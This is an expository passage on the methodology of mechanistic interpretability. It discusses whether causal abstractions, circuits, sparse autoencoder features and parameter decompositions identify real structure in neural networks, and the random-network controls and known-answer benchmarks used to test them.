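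The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout training, while the score with rotations roughly followed the model's own accuracy. During fitting, the flexible maps' scores often stayed low for a long time before suddenly jumping. In one of five training runs of the largest model, Sutter and colleagues never found a good map, perhaps because they had not tuned the search enough.

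### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

These results depend on elaborate maps, so they leave open whether simple maps would allow only one explanation. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues borrowed this idea from statistics and tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

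Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that got every answer right. They then looked for logical operations that fitted the activations of each circuit's neurons. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

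Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two diagrams. One computes "at least one input is 1, and not both", and the other computes "the first but not the second, or the second but not the first". They found 159 ways of assigning the diagrams' boxes to neurons that gave perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each diagram.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on up to four logical operations at once reduced the numbers but still left many.

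These counts exaggerate the disagreement. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list every formula that passed. There were four out of 56, with 12 assignments between them. The first formula is "not both, and at least one". The second, "not (both or neither)", uses the same neurons but reads them the opposite way, so a neuron stands for "neither" instead of "at least one". The other two add a redundant step. All four describe the same basic method, and none uses "the first but not the second". In this network, the test therefore favoured one method over the other, but it did not determine what each neuron stands for.

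The main example is harder to dismiss because two different methods of computing XOR passed the test in the same network. Either the network uses both methods at once, or the test doesn't show which one it uses.

A stricter test might rule out some of these explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states, and that researchers should show by experiment that anything they leave out doesn't matter. They did not repeat their searches under these rules, so we don't know how many explanations would pass. Their circuit test was lenient because it compared only answers. The minimality criterion that Wang and colleagues applied to the indirect-object circuit requires every part to make a difference, and would probably remove many of the 85 circuits. Preferring the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out one explanation in Méloux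 and colleagues' experiments.

### A swap that works for the wrong reason

Even a simple map can score perfectly while pointing to the wrong part of a network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It affects subspace patching, in which a researcher swaps only one or a few directions in the activations.

A network with three neurons can show the problem. Its input is 0 or 1. The first neuron copies the input, but nothing later in the network uses that copy. The second neuron is always 0, and the third also copies the input. The output is twice the second neuron's activation plus the third's, so it always equals the input, and only the third neuron is responsible for this.

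Now suppose a researcher runs the network on input 0 but replaces the *sum* of the first two neurons with its value on input 1, keeping their difference fixed. The sum and difference are both 0 on input 0, and the sum is 1 on input 1. The two neurons must therefore be equal and add up to 1, so both become 0.5.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
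| Second neuron | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third neuron | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output changes to 1, as it would if the network stored its input in the sum. Swapping from 0 into 1 works too. But if we set the first two neurons to zero, the network still gets every answer right. The swap moved information that the network doesn't use from the first neuron into the second, which affects the output but is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues show that the illusion also arises when researchers swap several directions at once, including on the indirect-object task.

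Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had helped develop distributed alignment search, replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, they argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on how one defines causality. Wu and colleagues also argued that an explanation found this way still lets us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues highlight this last point, and think the dispute disappears once both sides state what they want from an explanation.

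That is mostly right. In the three-neuron network, we can control the output through the sum, and if that is all we want, the swap result is accurate. But a researcher who says the network gets its answer *by using* the sum is wrong about what happens when nobody intervenes. The network does just as well without those two neurons, however we define causality.

### Which maps should count?

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation of sixteen activations has 120 free angles, too few to store a table of 65,280 answers. Sutter and colleagues' results include good evidence for this restriction. They used a task with three pairs of items, where the answer is True if the middle pair and at least one other pair match. One diagram has two boxes, one for "first and middle pairs match" and one for "middle and last pairs match", and outputs True if either box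 does. The other diagram checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, and outputs True if both checks succeed.

They trained some networks to use the first diagram and others the second. With rotations, the right diagram scored about 100 per cent at the second layer, while the wrong one scored about 75 per cent in the first group and 65 per cent in the second. With the flexible map, both diagrams scored nearly 100 per cent in both groups.

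With linear maps, a diagram can fail to match a network, which answers the objection that any diagram can be fitted to any network. A diagram that passes also gives us information that the outputs don't, which answers the objection that it only redescribes them. But the training had placed the boxes in particular neurons, where a rotation was bound to find them, and networks trained without this constraint may store information in other ways. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of an activation pattern encodes a symbol and the size of the pattern encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. They knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

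This is the dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title. If we allow non-linear maps, every set of boxes passes, but if we forbid them, we may miss boxes that are really there. When the linear score fell in the third layer of the matching network, the comparisons might no longer have been there, or they might have been in a form that a rotation can't isolate. Linear maps can mislead too. The sum in the three-neuron network is linear, and in the language models a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the rotation itself had partly learned the task.

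We could instead allow any map but penalise its complexity. This would exclude the map in the proof, which needs 65,280 entries for one box when the network's entire behaviour is a list of 256 answers. Complexity also seems to reflect something real about the network, since simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as the largest Pythia model learned the indirect-object task. But nobody has a principled way to decide how large the penalty should be, and so whether a rotation that scores 95 per cent is better evidence than a more complex map that scores 100. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to read a property from activations, and never settled it. A penalty for complexity therefore weakens the free fitting objection without fully answering it. It helps less with the objection about arbitrary boundaries, since many of the rival explanations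 of the XOR networks were about equally simple.

Another proposal is that boxes should correspond to parts that the network itself uses. This would directly answer the no location charge and rule out the sum in the three-neuron network, but it is hard to turn into a test. We could require the activations after a swap to look like ones the network normally produces. The three-neuron swap fails this test because it sets the second neuron, which is otherwise always 0, to 0.5. But the map in the proof could pass. To make the network answer True after a swap, we can choose activations so close to those for AABB that they look normal. We would need an independent way to identify the network's own parts before we could say that a map had left them out.

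Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several explanations at once, as physicists do with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This answers the charge that the boundaries are arbitrary by rejecting its premise that we need a reason to prefer one set of boxes. That is sensible for the XOR formulas that differ only in their labels, but it doesn't help with free fitting. If every correct diagram is acceptable for every network that does the task, we learn nothing about the particular network we're studying by accepting one.

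Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that it takes little for a network to implement a computation. On their account, a network implements a diagram relative to a class of permitted maps, and they are willing to permit any map. They even see the proof as a useful recipe for controlling a network according to any diagram we like. This seems too generous, because in the matching example we had to work out the diagram's answer before we could choose the activations, and anyone who can set a network's activations can make it output True without a diagram.

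More importantly, they argue that a network can implement a diagram without the diagram explaining much. If we only cared about one network's behaviour on a fixed list of inputs, they find it hard to see what more we could demand than a causal match. But we usually want to know what a network will do in cases we haven't tried, or after more training, and a map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to help with that. This reply accepts that free fitting can make a match empty, and tries to answer the objection by also requiring success on new inputs. At least one of Sutter and colleagues' empty matches fails this test. When they fitted the flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it no longer worked on the untrained model, but it still scored 100 per cent on the trained one.

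## How often do interpretability methods report structure that is not there?

Sutter and colleagues showed that their flexible map did just as well on untrained language models, which casts doubt on its perfect scores. The randomised-network control uses the same idea as a general check on interpretability methods. A researcher runs a method on a trained network and on one with the same layout but random weights. If the boxes look equally convincing for both, they are not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

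Checks like this are necessary because nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary network, so researchers cannot count a method's mistakes on one. They instead test methods on random networks, which have learned nothing, and on networks whose mechanism they built themselves.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analysis of the time reported spots in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations. It tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If a thousand spots contain only noise and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, about fifty will look significant.

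Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research has similar problems. They gave the language model BERT random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions in which its activations varied were correlated with the sentiment of the review. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

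The correlations might be luck, since there were many layers and directions to check. Luck is less likely to explain the probe's result, because even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that the activations produced by "terrible" tend to go with bad reviews. The information is then in the network, but it came from the words, not from training the network. The control can therefore reveal both structure that isn't there and structure that is there but wasn't learned.

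Méloux and colleagues turn the control into a significance test:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks).

They used 20 random networks. If none of them matches the trained network, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one does, *p* is 2/21, or 0.095.

They first applied the test to probes for sentiment, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. With probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed. When they probed a Pythia model for the locations of places, the final layers passed.

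BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. With 20 random networks, a layer fails the test if even one of them does as well, but with 200 it could pass even if nine did. The later layers' advantage over the random networks also tended to grow, which would be surprising if those layers had learned nothing relevant.

### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues call the control "a very low bar". They want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate, like a poll's estimate of how a country will vote, which rests on limited data and needs a margin of error. To define the estimate, a researcher specifies which questions the explanation should answer and how much each one counts, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure error. The best explanation is the one with the smallest value of

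*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(true answer to *q*, answer to *q* according to *e*),

where *e* is an explanation and *D* is the measure of error. In these terms, the best explanation is identifiable if no other allowed one does as well.

The three-box diagram and its rival both have zero error for a network that has mastered the matching task if the only questions are about the network's answers. Their errors can differ when questions about swapping activations are added.

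On this view, people can legitimately want different explanations of the same network, but once they decide what they want, there is a fact about which explanation is best. This is useful because it makes the free choices explicit, but it provides no method for making them. A researcher can still fit freely at an earlier stage, by picking the questions after seeing which ones a diagram answers well.

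### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the recent argument about random controls concerns sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations by combining a few "features" from a large dictionary. Individual neurons often have several roles, but researchers hope that each feature will have only one, such as responding to legal language.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For a layer that outputs 768 numbers, the autoencoder had 49,152 features, and up to 32 could be active at once. They picked 100 features from each autoencoder, and a language model wrote a description of each one after reading passages that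 strongly activated it. A model then used the description to judge whether the highlighted words in a passage activated the feature.

The descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, across model sizes and layers. The scoring method did give much lower scores in another control, where each occurrence of a word such as "security" entered the network as new random numbers. This suggests that the random networks did well because each word always entered them as the same numbers, and random weights preserved enough of the difference between words for an autoencoder to find it.

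Some of the descriptions were also poor. One feature from a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described the feature as responding to nouns for individuals or entities that possess something or have authority over it. Someone who read only this description would think the network had a box for an abstract idea.

A defender of autoencoders can reply that two sets of features with the same score may still differ in kind. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In the random models, features mostly responded to one or a few words. When they examined individual features in the largest model, they found some that responded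 to many different words and still fitted their descriptions well, but only in the trained version.

Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks. Their result is about the average score, which can't by itself support a claim that a network has learned an abstract concept.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed this up by randomising the autoencoder and leaving the network unchanged. Each feature has a direction, the pattern it adds to the rewritten activations. In one version, they started these directions at random and let training move them only slightly. On Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, these autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fitted, and 0.69 against 0.72 for whether a single feature could identify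 a concept such as a text's language. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, where a successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

These results are less damaging than they look, because directions allowed to change "slightly" could turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a 37-degree turn can bring a feature much closer to what it has to represent. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6. In another design, the share of activation variance that the autoencoder reproduced fell from 85 to 58 per cent.

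However, an autoencoder with fixed random directions identified concepts as well as a fully trained one in one comparison. Both scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. The dictionary had 73,728 features, and some will match almost any concept by chance. A researcher who picks the best match without correcting for the number of features searched repeats the mistake of the salmon study.

### Do published circuits pass statistical tests?

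A natural comparison for a circuit is a random set of connections from the same network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made this comparison for four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. They also set three stricter tests and checked them on two networks whose circuits they knew because a program had written the weights.

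- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outperform the full network about as often as the network outperforms the circuit.
- **Independence:** after the circuit has gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full network's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
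|---|---|---|---|
| Two written by a program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continues a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (names the next variable in a description of some code) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completes a date with a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit can fail the equivalence test even if it is only slightly worse than the network. It would fail if it did very slightly worse on every sentence, but pass if it did much worse on half of them and much better on the rest. Passing the independence test can also mislead, because networks pass when the researchers detect no relationship, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the test would miss one.

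The circuits did better in the comparison with random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the network's connections. The other two beat random circuits containing 30 per cent. This is good evidence that the researchers had found real structure, but they had also included connections they didn't need. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

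They also found that removing each of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random set of connections of the same size from outside the circuit. But for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, replacing activations throughout the whole network did less damage than replacing those in the circuit alone, which makes it hard to treat damage as a measure of a circuit's importance. The effect disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead, so it probably reflects the method of removal.

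### Would another sample give the same circuit?

If a circuit is a fact about the network, repeating the search with similar prompts should turn up much the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They used attribution patching, which quickly estimates the effects of many swaps from the slope of the network's output instead of carrying out each one. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one.

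Méloux and colleagues resampled the original data set by drawing prompts from it at random, allowing repeats. Circuits from the resampled data sets had an average overlap of 0.56, which means that two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. The overlap was 0.79 for circuits from newly generated data sets and 0.80 for those from paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling to be called stable.

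Part of the variation comes from the fast method and part from the network. In GPT-2 small, they also carried out the swaps one by one, and the true effect of a connection typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. The fast method's estimates often varied by more than their average.

Changing the search settings could make a bigger difference than changing the prompts. In one version of Llama, two sets of settings produced greater-than circuits with 10 and 28 connections that had only three in common. Yet the circuits were almost equally faithful, giving a different answer from the full model on 20 and 19 per cent of prompts. This supports the charge that the boundaries are arbitrary, because we can't use faithfulness to choose between the circuits. Two circuits for the indirect-object task shared only one connection, but this is weaker evidence because neither was a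 good explanation: both gave a different answer from the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reply that these kinds of variation have different causes and don't all matter equally. They improved the fast method by following how each activation actually changes as the input moves from one prompt to another. When they repeated the search on four samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits overlapped at least as much as with the older method, and often more, so some of the instability came from the older method.

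They also explain why a circuit can get an extreme faithfulness score on a single sentence, as Miller and colleagues had found for the indirect-object circuit. Suppose that switching from one prompt to another changes the full network's preference for the right answer by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The two changes differ by only 0.2, but the circuit's score is 2,100 per cent. The worst scores in Wu and colleagues' experiments usually came from sentences where the network's own preference had hardly changed. On those sentences, a bad score doesn't mean the circuit has missed something important.

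They are more pessimistic about whether circuits stay the same when the wording changes. In GPT-2 small, they looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject. The sentences fell into two groups by template, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with those for the other. This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases, but Méloux, Portet and Peyrard didn't paraphrase the verb task and compared circuits averaged over many prompts. An averaged circuit may be stable even if individual prompts use different circuits.

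The differences between templates matter in practice. When Wu and colleagues used a circuit found on one sentence to push the network towards plural verbs on another, they made it favour singular verbs instead. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in countless ways.

### Networks with known answers

A random control can show that a method reports structure that is not there, but not whether it misses structure that is. To measure both errors, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that converts a readable program into the weights of a transformer. Shi and colleagues took their two artificial circuits from networks of this kind.

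These networks are quite unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they never overlap features to store more of them than they have dimensions. A method might succeed on such a network only because there is so little else to find.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to contain particular circuits. Of these circuits, 85 came from compiled programs and one was a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and penalised the network whenever its answer differed from the one the intended circuit would give. An earlier technique did the same, but parts of the network outside the circuit sometimes affected the answer too, so Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for this. They trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until every test swap had the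 intended effect, or no effect if it was outside the circuit.

They then tested five ways of finding circuits. ACDC, which deletes connections one at a time, did clearly better than a method that learns which whole components to keep (*p* ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, which used circuits people had found by hand, had not settled which was better. Basic attribution patching did poorly, but a refined version that averages the slope over several steps between two inputs was a strong competitor to ACDC. The basic method can report the wrong connections even when there is a definite right answer.

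Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test on autoencoders, using artificial activations. They made each activation, a set of 100 numbers, by adding together about 20 features from a list of 3,200. When all the features were equally common, one autoencoder design recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Another recovered only three, though it accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in language models, the best design recovered 43 per cent and the other three between 7 and 9 per cent. All four accounted for 71 per cent of the variance, so a researcher who checked only how well they reproduced the activations could not have told that they had missed most of the features.

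*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared methods on four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It used four ordinary language models and one small model trained to contain a known indirect-object circuit. It scored each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them, so that the choice of size would not affect the comparison. It also fixed which inputs to swap and kept back a private test set, which for indirect objects used names and objects that did not appear in the public data.

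Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep were best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search was best at finding a particular box in the activations, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. The search had an advantage because it uses the diagram's answers to learn where the box is, whereas an autoencoder learns features without any information about the box. The result is still poor for autoencoders, because they are meant to provide better units than neurons.

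Only the small model in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has a known answer. On the other four, a method scores well by finding circuits that behave like the model or boxes that respond correctly to swaps. The benchmark makes comparisons between methods fairer, but a high score on those four models doesn't prove that a method has found the right parts.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary networks?

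Gupta and colleagues have some evidence that their specially trained networks resemble ordinary ones. For 11 tasks, they also trained networks in the usual way and removed the components that ACDC rejected at different thresholds. The resulting changes in accuracy were closer to those in the specially trained networks than to those in the compiled ones. The specially trained networks' weights also looked more natural than the compiled networks' weights. However, each network does only one small task, so it has little need to use the same neurons for several purposes, as language models do.

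The networks' training may also favour some methods. Swapping activations between inputs has exactly the intended effects in these networks because training penalised any others. ACDC uses the same sort of swap to search for circuits, so it might do less well in an ordinary network, where training did not encourage the parts to be so separate.

If a method can't find the circuit in a small artificial network that contains exactly one, we have little reason to trust it on a language model. Success on an artificial network is weaker evidence, because it can depend on the details of the test. The best autoencoder design's score fell from 99.9 to 43 per cent when the only change was that some features became more common than others.

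A known-answer network has a single correct circuit because its designers built it in, but an ordinary network may not have one. If GPT-2 small uses different connections for different prompt templates, two researchers who study the same task with different templates could find different circuits and both be right.

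## Do networks have parts of their own, or do researchers draw the boundaries?

If training had already divided the network into parts with separate jobs, researchers could use those parts as their boxes. The objection that the boundaries are arbitrary, because other boxes would work just as well, would then be much weaker. Researchers would not be choosing the boundaries to fit the behaviour, and if two of them drew different boundaries, at least one would be wrong.

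Every network has parts of a sort, because its programmers decide how many neurons and attention heads it will have. But they decide this before training, when no part has a job yet. Training might then spread one job over a thousand neurons, or give a single neuron five jobs. So we can't infer from the existence of neurons where the boundaries between jobs are, or whether there are any.

### Neurons with several jobs

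A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. They make poor boxes, because a diagram that labels this one "cat detector" is wrong whenever the neuron responds to a car.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as containing a cat. Each feature has a direction in the activations instead of its own neuron, and these directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied superposition in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

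Suppose that two neurons, whose activations can be negative, have to represent three features. When only one feature is present, the activations might be:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a feature, a later part of the network multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If only a cat is present, the totals are 1 for the cat and −0.5 for the other two features, so the network detects just the cat. If a cat and a car are both present, the two activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the network detects both features at half strength. This arrangement works best when features seldom occur together.

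If trained networks work like this, they do have parts of their own, but those parts are directions rather than neurons. The directions are hard to find. We could rotate all three together by any angle and the arrangement would work equally well, so we can learn little about the features from the particular mixture in one neuron, which is arbitrary.

A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. In one of them, the features' directions don't overlap but also don't line up with the neurons. An example is the two-neuron network that rotated its two inputs by 20 degrees. It had as many neurons as inputs, yet each neuron responded to both inputs.

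### Training replacement parts

Researchers who believed in superposition stopped trying to interpret neurons directly and trained new parts to stand in for them, most commonly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features that can closely reconstruct the original activations with only a few features active at once.

A transcoder uses a similar dictionary to imitate a step of the network's calculation, whereas an autoencoder describes the activations at one point. It learns to predict the output of a layer's neurons from their input, again with few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a single feature can contribute to the output of several layers.

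Researchers fit both to activations on large amounts of general text, not to evaluation scores or the particular behaviour they later want to explain. This partly answers the boxology objection. Someone who explains a refusal by a feature that responds to requests for weapons didn't create that feature to explain refusals. But they did choose it from tens of thousands of others after seeing the refusal, and they also made choices about how to train the dictionary.

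The most important of these choices is the size of the dictionary. A small one might have a single feature for dogs, while a larger one might split it into separate features for poodles, terriers and dogs in legal documents, which is called feature splitting. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that, in the extreme, a transcoder could have a separate feature for every item in its training data, making it no better than the 256-box diagram of the matching task. When they trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on a small language model, nearly all the features came into use at both sizes. The larger dictionaries were splitting features, not finding new ones. So the researchers, not the network, determined the number of boxes when they set the dictionary's size.

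The replacement parts in a dictionary also never reproduce the activations perfectly, so researchers who build circuits from them have to put the rest into an error term that nobody can interpret. Heap and colleagues found that an autoencoder's features can be as easy to describe in a random network as in a trained one.

### Dividing the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues tried to find boundaries that don't depend on researchers' choices by dividing up the network's weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, treats each table of weights as a set of simple pieces that add up to it. Each piece computes one weighted sum of the incoming numbers and adds one fixed pattern, scaled by that sum, to the outgoing numbers.

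Researchers can divide the same weights into parts in many ways. Suppose a layer receives *a* and *b* and outputs 3*a* + *b* and *a* + 3*b*. One division has a part for each output. Another has one part that computes *a* + *b* and adds twice that sum to both outputs, and a second part that computes *a* − *b*, adds it to the first output and subtracts it from the second. Both divisions give the same results, since 2(*a* + *b*) + (*a* − *b*) = 3*a* + *b* and 2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*) = *a* + 3*b*.

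To choose between divisions, the method has four objectives:

1. The pieces should add up to the original weights.
2. The network should need as few pieces as possible for any one input.
3. Removing any combination of the pieces it doesn't need, wholly or partly, should leave its output almost unchanged.
4. Each piece should be simple. Otherwise we could call the whole network one piece and stop there.

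If *a* and *b* are always either equal or opposite, the sum-and-difference division does better on the second objective. When the inputs are 1 and 1, their difference is zero, so the network needs only the piece for the sum, and when they are 1 and −1, it needs only the piece for the difference. The division with one piece per output would need both pieces every time. But if one of the inputs were always zero, the best division would have a piece for each input. The boundaries therefore depend on the inputs that researchers use as well as on the weights.

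A separate network estimates, from 0 to 1, how much each piece matters for each word of a text, and training lowers these estimates. Meanwhile, a program removes pieces with low estimates, choosing some removals at random and searching for others that do the most damage. Training adjusts the pieces so that these removals change the network's outputs as little as possible.

The third objective discourages splitting. If someone tried to cheat by replacing the sum piece with two copies, one for small inputs and one for large ones, each copy would have to do the whole job when the program removed the other. But their contribution to the output would then double when the program left both in place. If two pieces cancel each other out, both count as needed too, because removing only one does harm, even though removing both does not.

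Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They made 38,912 pieces available, of which the network used about 10,000 overall and an average of 205 for each word. They repeated the process with between half and four times as many pieces available, and the number in use, by a slightly different count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This is the best evidence that some boundaries come from the network, because changing how many pieces were available barely changed how many were used. But the count doesn't show that each run found the same pieces.

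The pieces also reproduce the network imperfectly. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that their method marked as necessary, the network predicted text about as well as it had after roughly a tenth of its training. Its output remained fairly good when the program searched for damaging removals for 20 steps, but a 160-step search found removals that ruined it. So the decomposition only partly meets the third objective, the one that best justifies calling the pieces real.

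Unlike a standard autoencoder or transcoder, this method fits its parts to the network's outputs. The original objection has less force here, because the outputs cover general text rather than one behaviour, and the parts must also keep the outputs the same through a huge variety of removals. Behavioural evaluation data don't include the results of such removals.

### A job that crosses attention heads

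One of Bushnaq and colleagues' case studies shows how the method can move a familiar boundary. On average, one of the six attention heads in the network's second layer gives most of its attention to the previous word. Researchers usually call such a head a previous token head, like those in the indirect-object circuit, and treat it as a box. But other heads in the same layer also attend strongly to the previous word.

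An attention head compares a "query" computed from the current word with "keys" computed from that word and earlier ones, and the matches determine where it attends. Bushnaq and colleagues found a query piece and a key piece that the network needed for 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of words, respectively. Both pieces had weights in several heads. The researchers calculated from these weights that the two pieces matched strongly when the words were close together and weakly or negatively when far apart.

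They tested this by removing query pieces one at a time. Only removing this piece greatly reduced attention to recent words. When they removed only the pair's contribution to the attention scores, attention to recent words disappeared in every head where it had been moderate or strong. The network therefore seems to have one mechanism for attending to recent words, spread over several heads, which a diagram with one box per head would divide among several boxes.

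A researcher could get this boundary wrong. The test measured where the heads attended, so it doesn't show how much the mechanism matters for any particular answer. Bushnaq and colleagues say that parts meeting all their objectives would be strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but they add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. They also aren't confident that they chose the best way to measure simplicity, and some parts seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. Researchers still chose the objectives, although those objectives greatly narrow the choice of boundaries.

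### The case for ordinary neurons

Neurons have one advantage over other directions in the activations, because the network applies ReLU to each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons' totals are 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If the network instead applied ReLU to their sum and difference, which are 0 and 2, both would stay the same, and converting back would give 1 and −1. Using the sum and difference in place of the neurons would therefore change what the network computes.

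After the activation function, the layer multiplies the activations by another set of weights, so each number in its output combines many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier researchers underrated neurons because they compared autoencoder features with these output numbers rather than with the activations. They looked for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output numbers. With a better estimate of each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the autoencoder features.

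In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped to popularise superposition, now argues that a network's own neurons are its interpretable building blocks and that the well-known evidence against this was misread. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a "working hypothesis".

Some of Cammarata's evidence concerns InceptionV1. According to a Newsroom America report on the essay (2026), he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also re-examined a circuit that he and Chris Olah had found in 2019, which was the field's first example of superposition. Information about cars had seemed to be stored across unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to recover, but he found that no later neuron recovers the car information.

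Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with newer design improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. This shows that a network can have interpretable neurons without being larger. It is weaker evidence about the original network, whose last layer is still hard to interpret when he retrains it. He says that even there, the least interpretable neurons he could find had started with one function and expanded to closely related ones.

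Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small ones, a single neuron covers many kinds of car, while larger ones have neurons for specific kinds. This resembles the feature splitting that occurs when a researcher enlarges an autoencoder's dictionary, but that changes only the description of the network. Cammarata's larger versions are different networks, and their boundaries may really be in different places. If so, a box diagram can be right about one network and wrong about another that does the same task.

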